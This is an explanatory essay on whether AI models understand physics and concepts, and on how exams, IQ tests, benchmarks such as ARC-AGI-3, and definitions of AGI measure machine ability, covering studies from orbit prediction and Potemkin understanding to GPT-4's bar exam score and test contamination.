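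Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it on the true gravitational force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the remaining points badly.

In a larger version of the test, a search program looked for the formula that best matched the network's predictions of force. It found a different formula for each of five samples. In one, force depends on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, and not on distance. That formula is probably just the best fit to a set of bad predictions, rather than a law of gravity the network had learned. The test was fair, because a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every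 time.

On the functional account, the network understood where planets go but not the forces on them. On the model-based account, the experiment is evidence against the network having Newton's model, but it does not show that the network had no model at all, or that predicting sequences can never lead to Newton's.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had represented positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The network therefore began training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned this. Without a reliable measure of distance, it was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

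Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own. They then varied how much of the past it could see:

| Positions the network could see | How well a probe read the ellipse (R²) | How well a probe read the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Last 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network given 100 of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. If it has only two, it can work out how fast the planet is moving but also needs to know how gravity will change that motion, so a short memory pushes it towards learning Newton's law of gravity.

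The network with the long memory made better predictions, however, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to small errors. Predictive accuracy alone therefore did not favor the Newtonian version. An ellipse is also a correct description of an orbit, so on the model-based account this network understood something about orbits, though not gravity. Liu and colleagues read the internal numbers but did not change them to see whether the predictions also changed, so their evidence is weaker than that from the altered Othello board. They speculate that the force-based version would work better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test that.

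Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. In each solar system, the force multiplied by the squared distance from the sun was constant (about 0.0212 in the paper's printed example), but most of the predictions were poor. The models did not recognise Newton's law in the data, though they could surely have recited it if asked.

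Newer models have similar trouble with laws they can't have read about. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave three models five attempts each at such laws. The first stage was to work out the law, which Claude Opus 4.7 did four times, GPT-5.5 twice and Gemini 3.1 Pro once. No model passed every stage in any attempt. The most common first mistake was failing to see that one law covered all the domains, even when a model could describe what happened in each. That resembles a network with a different law of gravity for every sample. All three models have since had successors.

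### Right definitions, wrong examples

A person who can define a haiku can usually tell whether a poem is one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for language models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

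The study tested seven models: Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misjudged whether something was an example of it in about 27% of cases, where guessing would be wrong in 50%. They also failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% when asked to edit one. Claude did best at producing examples, failing 23% of the time, and Qwen did worst, failing 62% of the time.

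(The published error rate for recognising examples is 0.55, because Mancoridis and colleagues double it so that 1 means guessing. A critical blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. The post then halves all three rates, although only the first was doubled, and so makes the models look better than they were.)

The post's better objection is that the study has no human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every misunderstanding. But students do memorise definitions they can't apply. The human error rate would probably be below 40%, as the post's author also suspects, but without measuring it nobody can say how much the models differ from people.

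The failures are evidence against functional understanding of these concepts, at least if understanding has to be reliable. They also suggest that a model may draw on separate parts of what it has learned to define a concept and to use it, rather than on a single internal model. A lack of grounding may explain some of the failures with rhyme, because a model that reads tokens doesn't hear how words sound, but it can't explain the failures in game theory.

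Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example and later judge it. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its example about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. But o3-mini was less consistent than GPT-4o when the models had to write new questions about a concept, answer them and grade the answers. Its grade conflicted with its answer in about 33% of cases, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

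Nobody seems to have repeated the study on the leading models of late 2026, and the seven models it tested are now old. The closest recent evidence comes from *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), in which agents had to work out rules in the video game Minecraft and use them to build working circuits. Hints about what to look for roughly doubled the agents' success rates, adding 15 to 27 percentage points, but a gap of 36 to 57 points remained because of problems with skills such as spatial reasoning and writing code.

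By November, understanding concepts was no longer the main obstacle for language models in physics. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) examined 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at research tasks and found that the common problems were a lack of rigour (48%), poor physical judgement in making decisions (34%) and weak use of the literature (27%). Most failures did not come from wrong calculations or misunderstood physics.

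### Agreeing on the results and disagreeing about understanding

Two people can accept every result in these studies and still disagree about whether the models understand anything. Someone who holds the functional account would say that Claude 3.5 Haiku understands two-digit addition because it gets the sums right. Someone who holds the experiential account would say that the studies don't show any understanding because none of them measured experience. More correct sums wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both people already expect the model to add correctly.

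People who share a definition of understanding can also disagree about how to apply it. Two people who both require an internal model may disagree about whether representing an elliptical orbit is enough or whether the network must represent forces. They can settle this by saying "understands orbits" or "understands gravity" instead of "understands physics".

*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of the disagreement was probably about what models could do, but respondents also had to decide for themselves which senses of "understand" were non-trivial. The result can't show how much of the disagreement was about the meaning of the word.

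People who disagree about whether a language model understands can each list the mistakes they expect it to make. If their lists are the same, they disagree only about what to call the model, and an employer deciding whether to use it can ignore the disagreement.

### Which accounts predict anything about unfamiliar work

The functional account predicts that a system will keep doing well on tasks like those it has already done well, but it doesn't specify which tasks are alike. Two tasks that look the same to a person may differ in difficulty for a model. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the steps were identical. Later reasoning models did much better, but their accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was.

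The model-based account gives a reason to expect success or failure. In another experiment described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly on ordinary routes, but their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced unlikely but valid detours. The street map implied by their predictions contained impossible streets and flyovers.

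Training on a wider range of cases can help a network form a coherent internal model. An Othello network trained on random games passed tests of this coherence, while one trained on championship games did not, probably because good players never reach most strange positions. Much of what people write about their work may have a similar gap, because it describes sensible ways of doing things and leaves out odd situations that nobody thought worth recording.

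In the scores published by Vafa and colleagues, networks that did better on their test of Othello positions were worse at learning new tasks about the board. The paper reports the opposite, which would be more direct evidence for the model-based account, but it gives the correlations without plus or minus signs. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlations with accuracy on the three tasks are the same size but negative (about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), largely because one untrained network had an extreme score and low accuracy. Another comparison in the same data is more favourable to the model-based account. A transformer that had learned to predict moves could then learn to say which colour had more discs on the board with 96% accuracy, against 75% for one that started from nothing. It had learned something from the moves that helped with a new task, though this doesn't show whether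 it had learned to represent the complete board.

The grounded account predicts that language models will make mistakes about things people rarely put into words. Keller and Eisenmann describe a puzzle in which a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 could solve this, but often failed when the bag was transparent and she could see the popcorn. Other researchers found that spelling out what such details imply, for instance that people can see into a transparent bag, removed many of the errors. The models could reason about beliefs but had missed what the woman could see.

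Later evidence for this prediction is mixed. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) tested models that accept images, and found that those that passed separate tests of perception and basic physics were barely more likely to predict what would happen in a scene. In *RoboQuest* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol controlled robots that had to search for hidden information and act on it. The models failed most of the time, mostly because they looked in the wrong places or made bad decisions, although they could reliably carry out the physical actions once someone gave them the information. Being able to perceive and act was not enough to give them good judgement about what to look for.

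The experiential account predicts nothing about performance without a further claim about what experience is for. One such claim is that only a conscious being can exercise good judgement in a new situation, which would matter a great deal to employers if true. But if a machine showed good judgement, a defender of the claim could conclude that it must be conscious, and nobody has a test that would prove otherwise. Employers would still learn more by watching how the machine handled new situations than by asking whether it was conscious.

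The accounts that make predictions can bear on economic effects, but a deeper model isn't always more useful. An observatory deciding where to point its telescope should choose the network that fits ellipses, because that network forecasts orbits more accurately. A company that plans to fire a rocket engine halfway through a journey needs a model that includes forces, because the spacecraft leaves its old ellipse when the engine starts.

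## What exams and IQ tests measure in people and in machines

Employers can rarely watch a candidate work for a year before hiring them, so they rely on exams, which test only a few of the abilities a job needs. The American bar exam has multiple-choice questions, essays and practical writing exercises, but it does not test negotiating, keeping a client calm or noticing that the client has left something out. Examiners count on the fact that, in people, the things that help with the exam, such as years of study, effort and general ability, also tend to help with the rest of the job.

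A score is only useful for the conclusions it supports. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* illustrates this with cheating. Examiners disqualify a candidate who saw the exam paper the night before, however high the score, because the score no longer shows what the candidate knows.

The correlation can also break down even when nobody has seen the exam early. *Economics of Everyday Life #3* (Sheremeta, 2026) describes a study that followed 26,811 students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, they scored 18% higher on homework and finished it 30% faster, but within six months their closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%. Homework marks had been useful to teachers because they tracked learning, and for these students they stopped tracking it. Students who adopted AI but kept spending about as long on homework as classmates without it saw very little drop in their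 exam scores.

### Validity and measurement invariance

Validity is the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion drawn from it. It depends on how the test is used. A driving test can be valid for deciding who may drive to work but useless for picking a racing team. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to check validity. Content validity is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of an ability, and predictive validity is whether scores predict later performance. Researchers can also check that scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities.

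Comparing two groups requires something more, which psychologists call measurement invariance. A test has it if a score means the same thing in both groups. Put more exactly, two candidates with the same ability must have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

A maths paper with long word problems in English fails this condition if some pupils have only just started learning English. A pupil who scores 50% may be strong at maths but weak in English, while a native speaker with the same score may be weak at maths. Ranking GPT-4 among law graduates assumes that the bar exam is invariant between people and language models, and nobody had shown that it was.

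### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 100 people sit a professional exam and 60 of them are competent, meaning that they could do the whole job. If 90% of the competent candidates pass and 20% of the others do, the results look like this:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent (60)** | 54 | 6 |
| **Not competent (40)** | 8 | 32 |

Of the 62 candidates who pass, 54 are competent, so a pass raises the chance that a candidate is competent from 60% to 87%. The chance rises because competent candidates are 4.5 times as likely to pass as the others.

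Now suppose that a machine would pass 90% of the time whether or not it had the wider competence, because it has learned from many textbooks and old exam papers. If the chance that it had the competence was 60% before the exam, a pass leaves that chance at 60%. If it would pass only 60% of the time without the competence, a pass raises the chance from 60% to 69%.

The starting figure is also harder to justify for a machine. Examiners can check how people who passed in earlier years went on to perform, but in March 2023 GPT-4 had no such track record in legal practice. A pass still shows that the machine can answer exam questions, which is useful for work that resembles answering them.

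### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam is true only if GPT-4 earned the reported 298 points out of 400 and that score beats about 90% of candidates. OpenAI described its percentiles in general as conservative. For instance, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* counts a top mark in Advanced Placement Biology as only the 85th percentile, because 15% of students get it.

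The bar exam figure was not conservative. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles for it, and OpenAI cited no source. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, found that the figure matched unofficial charts based on the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, estimated where the same score would fall in other groups:

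| GPT-4's percentile among ... | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The abstract of the paper gives 48th for the whole exam among people who passed, but the tables and text give 45th.) The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. The researchers who had run the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

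Martínez also checked the score itself. GPT-4 got 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions right in his runs, almost the same as the 75.7% in the original ones. The essay score is much less certain. Official graders use a detailed marking guide for each question and train on the same 30 essays until their marks agree. The lawyers who graded GPT-4 had no such training, and they compared its essays with sample "good answers" from Maryland whose marks had not been published. Martínez told a New York State Bar Association course that essays, GPT-4's weak point, are the part of the exam closest to lawyers' daily work, as Alexander (2024) reports in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*.

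GPT-4's rank also depended on the prompt. When simply asked to answer, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, which would place it at the 48th percentile of people who passed. A carefully written prompt with worked examples raised its score to 79.5%, which would place it at the 82nd percentile. Human candidates also prepare, but they all take the exam under the same conditions.

GPT-4 still passed comfortably, scoring 298 when most states that use the exam set the pass mark at about 270. GPT-3.5 had reached only the 2nd percentile among first-time candidates. But comparing GPT-4 with a fairer group of people doesn't establish that the exam measures the same thing in GPT-4 as in people. Martínez notes that people sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 retains much of its training text in some form. Megan Ma and Jay Mandal of CodeX, a Stanford centre that helped to run the test,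 raised "The Big So What", their name for the unanswered question of what passing such exams represents for a model.

### Contamination

Soon after GPT-4's launch, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave two reasons, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, why its exam results were very weak evidence of its ability to do professional work.

The first was contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Their evidence came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He, a programmer, found that the model solved all ten easy problems he tried from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard, the chance that the ten solved problems would all be the older ones is about 1 in 185,000. Narayanan and Kapoor then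 tried problems from different weeks of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. It could also produce a link to the contest a problem came from, given only the problem's title and no internet access.

OpenAI had checked whether its exam questions appeared in the training data, but not very thoroughly. Its software took three random 50-character strings from each question and looked for exact copies in the data. If a website had reprinted a question with the names and numbers changed, the software could easily have missed it.

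The evidence from programming doesn't apply directly to the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in a footnote that the bar exam was probably the one test that used fresh questions. Even that is doubtful, because Martínez says the multiple-choice questions were official ones that the exam's publisher had released and anyone could buy from a reseller. A paywall makes copies on the open web less likely but doesn't rule them out. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* concludes that nobody outside OpenAI can verify the claim that there was no contamination.

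Their second reason would apply even to a fresh exam. Professional exams give a lot of weight to subject knowledge, which language models have in abundance, and little to practical skills. A model that has read thousands of similar questions can also get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs. "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day," they wrote. In the terms of the worked example, they thought a model without the wider competence had a high chance of passing.

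By 2026, there was little doubt that a leading model could pass a licensing exam. Bar exam scores for the newest models are hard to find, perhaps because people already expect them to pass. In medicine, researchers now use exam questions to rank AI systems. Vishwanath and colleagues published a comparison in Nature Medicine in 2026 that used a set of medical questions called MedQA as one of its three stages, and general-purpose language models beat specialised clinical tools. The blog post *A bitter lesson for medicine, or a benchmark problem?* objects that the comparison made one tool's short, heavily referenced answers look like a weakness, when they may be what a doctor wants.

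### Caplan's midterm

Other people concluded from bad exam answers that AI had a lasting limit. The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, and it got a D. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and he saw no reason to think this one was different. In January 2023, Caplan announced in *AI Bet!* that he had bet $500 against Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Barnett wins if, by 30 January 2029, an AI gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each.

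GPT-4 came out two months later and got an A on the same midterm, scoring 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on the exam, since he had published it and his answers on his blog, but well-informed friends assured him that GPT-4 had no newer training data.

Caplan published GPT-4's marks on his eight-question exam in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. Two questions were about what a particular economist had written, and GPT-4 got full marks on both. It got 21 out of 40 on the other four true-or-false questions, which required reasoning about wages, education and employment. In one, the government starts licensing car mechanics without improving their work. Their wages would rise, because there would be fewer mechanics and no less demand for them, but GPT-4 said that a rise was not guaranteed and got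 3 out of 10. It did much better on two longer problems, with 32 out of 40. Its memory for texts helped its mark, but it would still have got an A without the two questions about economists' writing. Its mark would then have been 53 out of 80, or 66%, and Caplan gives an A from 60%.

Caplan repeated the test in autumn 2023 with the midterm for a new course that had no past exams. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the top mark. The bet formally runs until 2029, but Caplan said in The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) that he expected to lose.

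The D was therefore a poor guide to what language models could do three months later, and even to what ChatGPT could do at the time. In *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a standard American test. Compared with students who had just finished an introductory course, it ranked at the 91st percentile in microeconomics and the 99th in macroeconomics. Yet on questions from second-year exams at the University of Rochester, ChatGPT scored zero out of 90 and GPT-4 scored four, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*.

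Some of this spread must come from the examiners and from how hard the questions were. But a lecturer would be astonished by a student who reached the 99th percentile on one economics test and got nothing at all on another. People's scores on different tests of one subject usually go together, and that lets a single exam stand in for the subject. ChatGPT's scores did not go together, so no single one of them said much about its grasp of economics. (If Hanson is right that most students answer from shallow associations, the exams are less informative about people, too.)

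### How a language model gets an IQ

An IQ score is a rank. The test's publisher gives the questions to a large sample of people and sets the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 115 is higher than about 84% of the sample's scores. Psychologists care about this rank because, in people, it correlates with many abilities the test doesn't measure.

The two early estimates for ChatGPT, 83 and 155, show how much the score depends on the choice of test. The higher one used only verbal questions, which suit a language model. Most later scores come from the website TrackingAI.org, which gives language models an online test published by the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. Its questions are visual puzzles in which the test-taker picks the shape that completes a pattern. Jaš (2025) analysed scores of this kind and found that older models clustered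 around the human average, while many released within the previous year reached the top 10%. By April 2026, two models had reached 145, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026).

The Norwegian test and solutions to it are available online, so TrackingAI also keeps a set of unpublished questions. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 136 on the public test in 2025 but only 116 on the unpublished one. For a person, that is the difference between the top 2% and the top 15%. An obvious possible explanation is that o3 was trained on the public questions or their solutions, though the unpublished questions may also be harder. Either way, these scores are much less precise than people imply when they quote them to the nearest point.

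Scores on unpublished questions have also risen since then. AIgazine's *AI models hit 98th percentile* describes offline test results from 2026 that correspond to an IQ of about 131. If the two offline tests are comparable, models have gained about 15 points on questions they are unlikely to have seen.

Human norms don't apply to a machine's test score, even when the puzzles are new to the machine. A person who completes unfamiliar patterns quickly will probably also learn a new job quickly, because both draw on the same memory, attention and reasoning. Nobody has shown that the same holds for language models. Heaven reports that GPT-3 beat a group of undergraduates on some tests of analogy, but it would have done badly at the undergraduates' summer jobs.

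Other IQ figures for AI don't come from IQ tests. A website described in VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) converts a model's results on other tests into an IQ using "hand-calibrated difficulty curves", so the site's makers decide which result counts as which IQ. The LessWrong post *What AI scores while we can still keep score* converts by rarity instead. It estimates that a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad is a one-in-eight-million achievement among Americans, and that this corresponds to a "Math IQ" of 177. The arithmetic is correct, but the same method would give a calculator an arithmetic IQ above 177, because fewer than one person in eight million can multiply two ten-digit numbers in a thousandth of a second.

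### Benchmarks without an agreed definition

AI researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Unlike exams and IQ tests made for people, benchmarks can be designed for machines. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. That leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a definition that most researchers would accept. The figures are approximate because two experts reviewing the same benchmark agreed only moderately well.

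The definition of a skill determines which tasks belong in a test of it. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators. The contest uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can solve the same problems with awkward numbers. This hardly matters for teenagers, who can use a calculator for larger numbers if they know how to solve the problem. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

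Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. One social bias benchmark ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model.

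Models might have one broad ability that helps with everything, or the companies with the most money might train models that are better at everything. The rankings don't show which explanation is right, and researchers have built other tests to measure generality directly. But the result does weaken the common argument that a model that does well on a reasoning benchmark must be reasoning, not just recalling, since the benchmark may not distinguish the two.

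### Questions nobody had published

Contamination was a good explanation for GPT-4's results on old programming problems, but it can't explain all later results, because models have also done well on new questions. The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad set new problems every year. In July 2026, two AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 out of 42 there, under the same official grading as the human contestants.

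Experts have also written much harder tests. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Nature, 2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, to which nearly 1,000 experts contributed. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. When they released the exam in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The scores were low partly because the organisers had kept only questions that those leading models got wrong, so they were no better evidence of a lasting limit than Caplan's D.

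In October 2026, physicists released TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields would take much longer. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. It could search the literature and write its own programs, but had no human hints. Tabarrok (2026), the economist who settles any grading disputes in Caplan's bet, reported the result in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*.

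Astra's 49 correct answers out of those 50 are excellent evidence that it can solve problems of this kind, because a machine with no ability in physics would have almost no chance of getting that many right. They are weaker evidence that it can do the rest of a physicist's work. A person who solved 49 of them would almost certainly be a careful researcher with good judgement, but Astra often lacked both rigour and judgement in the FrontierPhysics research tasks.

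Examiners could measure how well exam scores predict a model's other work, as they do for people. They would give many models the same exam, have them do the job, and check whether the higher scorers did it better. This requires tests built from real jobs, which take longer to run and cost more to mark than multiple-choice papers.

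## General intelligence and attempts to measure it in machines

Researchers have to define general intelligence before they can test a machine for it, and different definitions lead to different conclusions about the same system. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind classed ChatGPT as an early form of AGI. Two years later, another group gave GPT-4, the best model behind ChatGPT in 2023, 27 points out of 100 on its scorecard. GPT-4 also fell far short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

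### Five definitions

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, wanted a definition that did not depend on people at all. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter, another AI theorist, proposed adding up an agent's performance over every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be anything that gives rewards and that a computer could simulate, such as a coin-guessing game or a stock market. E is the set of all such environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so it is larger for more complicated environments. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs a 20-bit program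 has a weight of about one in a million. The weighted total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, called this the best case he knew of for "universal intelligence".

Nobody can calculate Υ, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program for each. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can drastically change agents' scores, and they therefore called the measure "entirely subjective". The formula still clearly defines an ideal in which an agent is more intelligent if it does well in more kinds of situation.

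Legg and Hutter measured intelligence only by how well an agent performs, regardless of what it needed to reach that level. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected in 2019 that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Suppose two people with the same background reach the same level of skill at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. By Chollet's definition, the person who needed 50 games is more intelligent.

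Chen and colleagues, who argued in Nature that general intelligence had already arrived, did not count slow learning against a system, writing that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays just as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that this comparison understates the difference, since a child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the words a model needs. Which of them is right depends on what the definition is used for. Learning speed matters little to an employer who wants a report written today, but it matters a great deal if the job will change next month.

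*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing and speed, and takes the list from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. The total hides such gaps, since a system could score 90 and still remember nothing about a client from one conversation to the next.

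The DeepMind researchers used a grid instead of a single total. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other gives the level of performance, from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman". They classified the chess program Stockfish as narrow and superhuman, and ChatGPT as general and emerging. The grid allows someone to say that AGI exists without claiming that it performs well, but it doesn't specify how many tasks a system must be able to do to count as general.

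OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote this as one of several definitions that they think mainly suit the people who offer them. That may be so, but this definition is clear enough to test, and it concerns the economy directly. It is also very demanding, because no single person outperforms others at most kinds of work.

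### One scale or a strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with poor performance at others. Even in its best subjects, they expect it to sometimes make errors that few people would make. They argue against the assumption behind most talk of AGI that intelligence runs along a line from narrow machines through people to superintelligence.

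GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has this kind of profile. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a comparison by the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, lists OpenAI's reported scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automation. Suppose a rival scored 70% and 60% on these tests. Astra would have the higher average if both tests counted equally (69.5% to 65%), but the rival would if automation counted double (63.3% to 60.1%). Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every overall score has this problem, because another set of weights will always be about as reasonable and give a very different result.

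Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compared two independent rankings that disagreed about Astra. Epoch AI combined more than 50 benchmarks and put Astra clearly first. Artificial Analysis used a different selection and gave it 61 points, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard for general intelligence. Apes presumably have some general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling, and judging them by human abilities is no fairer than judging people by whether they can echolocate like dolphins. A silly mistake by an AI therefore does not show that it lacks general intelligence.

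The argument works better for comparing machines with people than for comparing machines with each other. If one model beats another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for supposedly different abilities often rank models in similar ways. A single scale may therefore work quite well for showing that GPT-6 is ahead of GPT-4, but it is a poor measure of how far either is from a person, because people's strengths differ from those of models.

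Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that language models have been general from the start. He and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting words is a special task because doing it well requires a lot of knowledge about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. A language model has no clean separation between its language and its reasoning, unlike people, who can lose the ability to use words through brain damage but still play chess or compose music.

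Hanna and Bender draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact about training. They describe a chatbot as a program that is good only at predicting words from other words, and they treat claims of general ability as hype. Since 2023, models trained first on prediction have written software, operated computers and proved theorems, which supports Agüera y Arcas on this point. But his claim is only about breadth. Musser describes the first large language models as "barely articulate", so if they were already general, a system can have general intelligence and still be of little use to an employer.

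### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. By the end of 2025, leading models were scoring above 90% on the first version, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

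ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, then hired game designers. Its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced hundreds of turn-based games with no instructions or stated goals. At each step, the system receives a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. It has to try actions, see what changes, guess what the shapes are and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The games use no language or specialist facts, and people who have never seen them can solve them all.

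Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the benchmark scores a system by comparing the number of actions it takes on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. A system scores 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than this human baseline. This makes the benchmark a test of Chollet's definition, since a system that finds the answer only after thousands of random moves gets little credit.

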